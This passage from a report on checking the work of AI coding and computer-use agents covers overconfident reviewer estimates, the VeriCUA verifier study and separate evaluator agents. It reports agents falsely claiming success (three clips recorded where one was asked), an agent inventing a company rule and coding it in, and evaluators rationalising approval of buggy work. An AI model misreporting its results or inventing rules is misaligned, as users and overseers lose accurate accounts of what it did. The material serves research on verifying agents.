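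The estimates for finished work were too high and barely separated good patches from bad. The area under the ROC curve was between 51% and 58%, where 50% is guessing. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better for all three models, at 53% to 64%, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the early estimate was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer who saw the finished patch found its logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

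Estimates like these can undermine a rule that weighs the harm of a bad patch against the benefit of a good one. Suppose the two are equal, so the agent should submit a patch only if its chance of success is above 50%. An agent that relied on GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% would submit the patch, even though the true chance of success was 35%. A statistical correction can lower the average estimate to 35%, but because the estimates barely separate good patches from bad, most corrected estimates would be close to 35%, and the agent would submit almost nothing.

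Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. If a user had accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70%, the false-positive rate would have been 72% with the ordinary prompt and 45% with the bug-hunting one. The bug-hunting review also cost more than twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the reviewer had only become stricter. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This suggests that these two models got better at telling good patches from bad, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

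### What the agent can observe

An agent that can run code or inspect the result has less to work out than a reviewer who can only read the code. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured how much this helps agents that operate phones and computers. The agent and the verifier both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so this was self-verification. A simple verifier saw the instruction and the final screenshot. VeriCUA could also look through files, databases and settings after the agent had finished, and chose what to inspect next based on what it had found.

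| Environment | Verifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Final screenshot | 70% | 15% | 79% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | VeriCUA | 88% | 8% | 91% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Final screenshot | 75% | 28% | 68% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VeriCUA | 71% | 14% | 80% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Final screenshot | 60% | 25% | 43% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | VeriCUA | 60% | 5% | 77% |

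VeriCUA gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of cases, which count here as rejections. Its recall would otherwise be higher.

Checking stored data can correct both false positives and false negatives, as two phone tasks show. In the first, the user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips instead and reported success. The screenshot verifier accepted this, but the phone's media store showed three new files. In the second, the agent queued some tracks in the order requested. The screenshot verifier rejected the result, but the app's database showed that the tracks were in the right order.

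Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld without access to stored data. Adding that access raised recall from 58% to 88%, while false positives stayed at 3 out of 41. A more lenient prompt would probably have raised both recall and false positives. Repeating the check with the same tools helped only a little, as with repeated votes on plans, but a further check that could look at images helped more.

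The false-positive rate over all failed runs may still give too favourable a picture, because it includes runs in which the agent admitted failure. VeriCUA accepted about 20% of the agent's false reports of success, which are the failures most likely to mislead a user.

The feedback an agent gets from its actions is sometimes too weak to show whether its solution is right. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. A misspelled field name produced an error message, so the agent could fix it, but a breach of company policy produced none. In one case, the agent invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be kept in the fridge, and wrote working code to put them there.

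A weak test helps if the agent uses it alongside its own check, like the partial checkers described earlier, but it can do harm if the agent treats a pass as proof. For example, an agent whose own check has a 30% false-positive rate will accept more invalid results if it skips that check and relies on a test that passes 50% of them.

VeriCUA had 28 false positives on OSWorld when judged against the benchmark's checking programs, but those programs had wrongly marked about 18 of the runs as failures. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false-positive rate from 14% to about 5%.

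### Separating the evaluator from the builder

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes how one of its engineers used Claude to build whole applications over several hours. Agents evaluating their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, so the engineer had a separate agent do the evaluation. That agent was also lenient, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the builder criticise its own work.

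The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, rather than relying on reading the code, and tested it against criteria the two agents had agreed on before the work began. One stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. When one agent built a similar program alone, the result looked right, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls.

At first, the evaluator often found real bugs but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, much like the models that found faults in C programs and dismissed them. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions several times. The evaluator still missed some bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. The post gives no error rates, and the full system also included a separate planning agent, so the evaluator's own contribution is unclear.

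Using a different model as the evaluator would not be enough to remove the leniency. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates were too high for every combination of evaluator and patch-writing model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

The game-making program cost more than 20 times as much with the full arrangement as with a single agent. After moving to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer cut the evaluation to one pass at the end. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the new model did reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones, as the formula for verifier gain predicts. Even a small gain can justify the cost of an evaluator when an action is irreversible.
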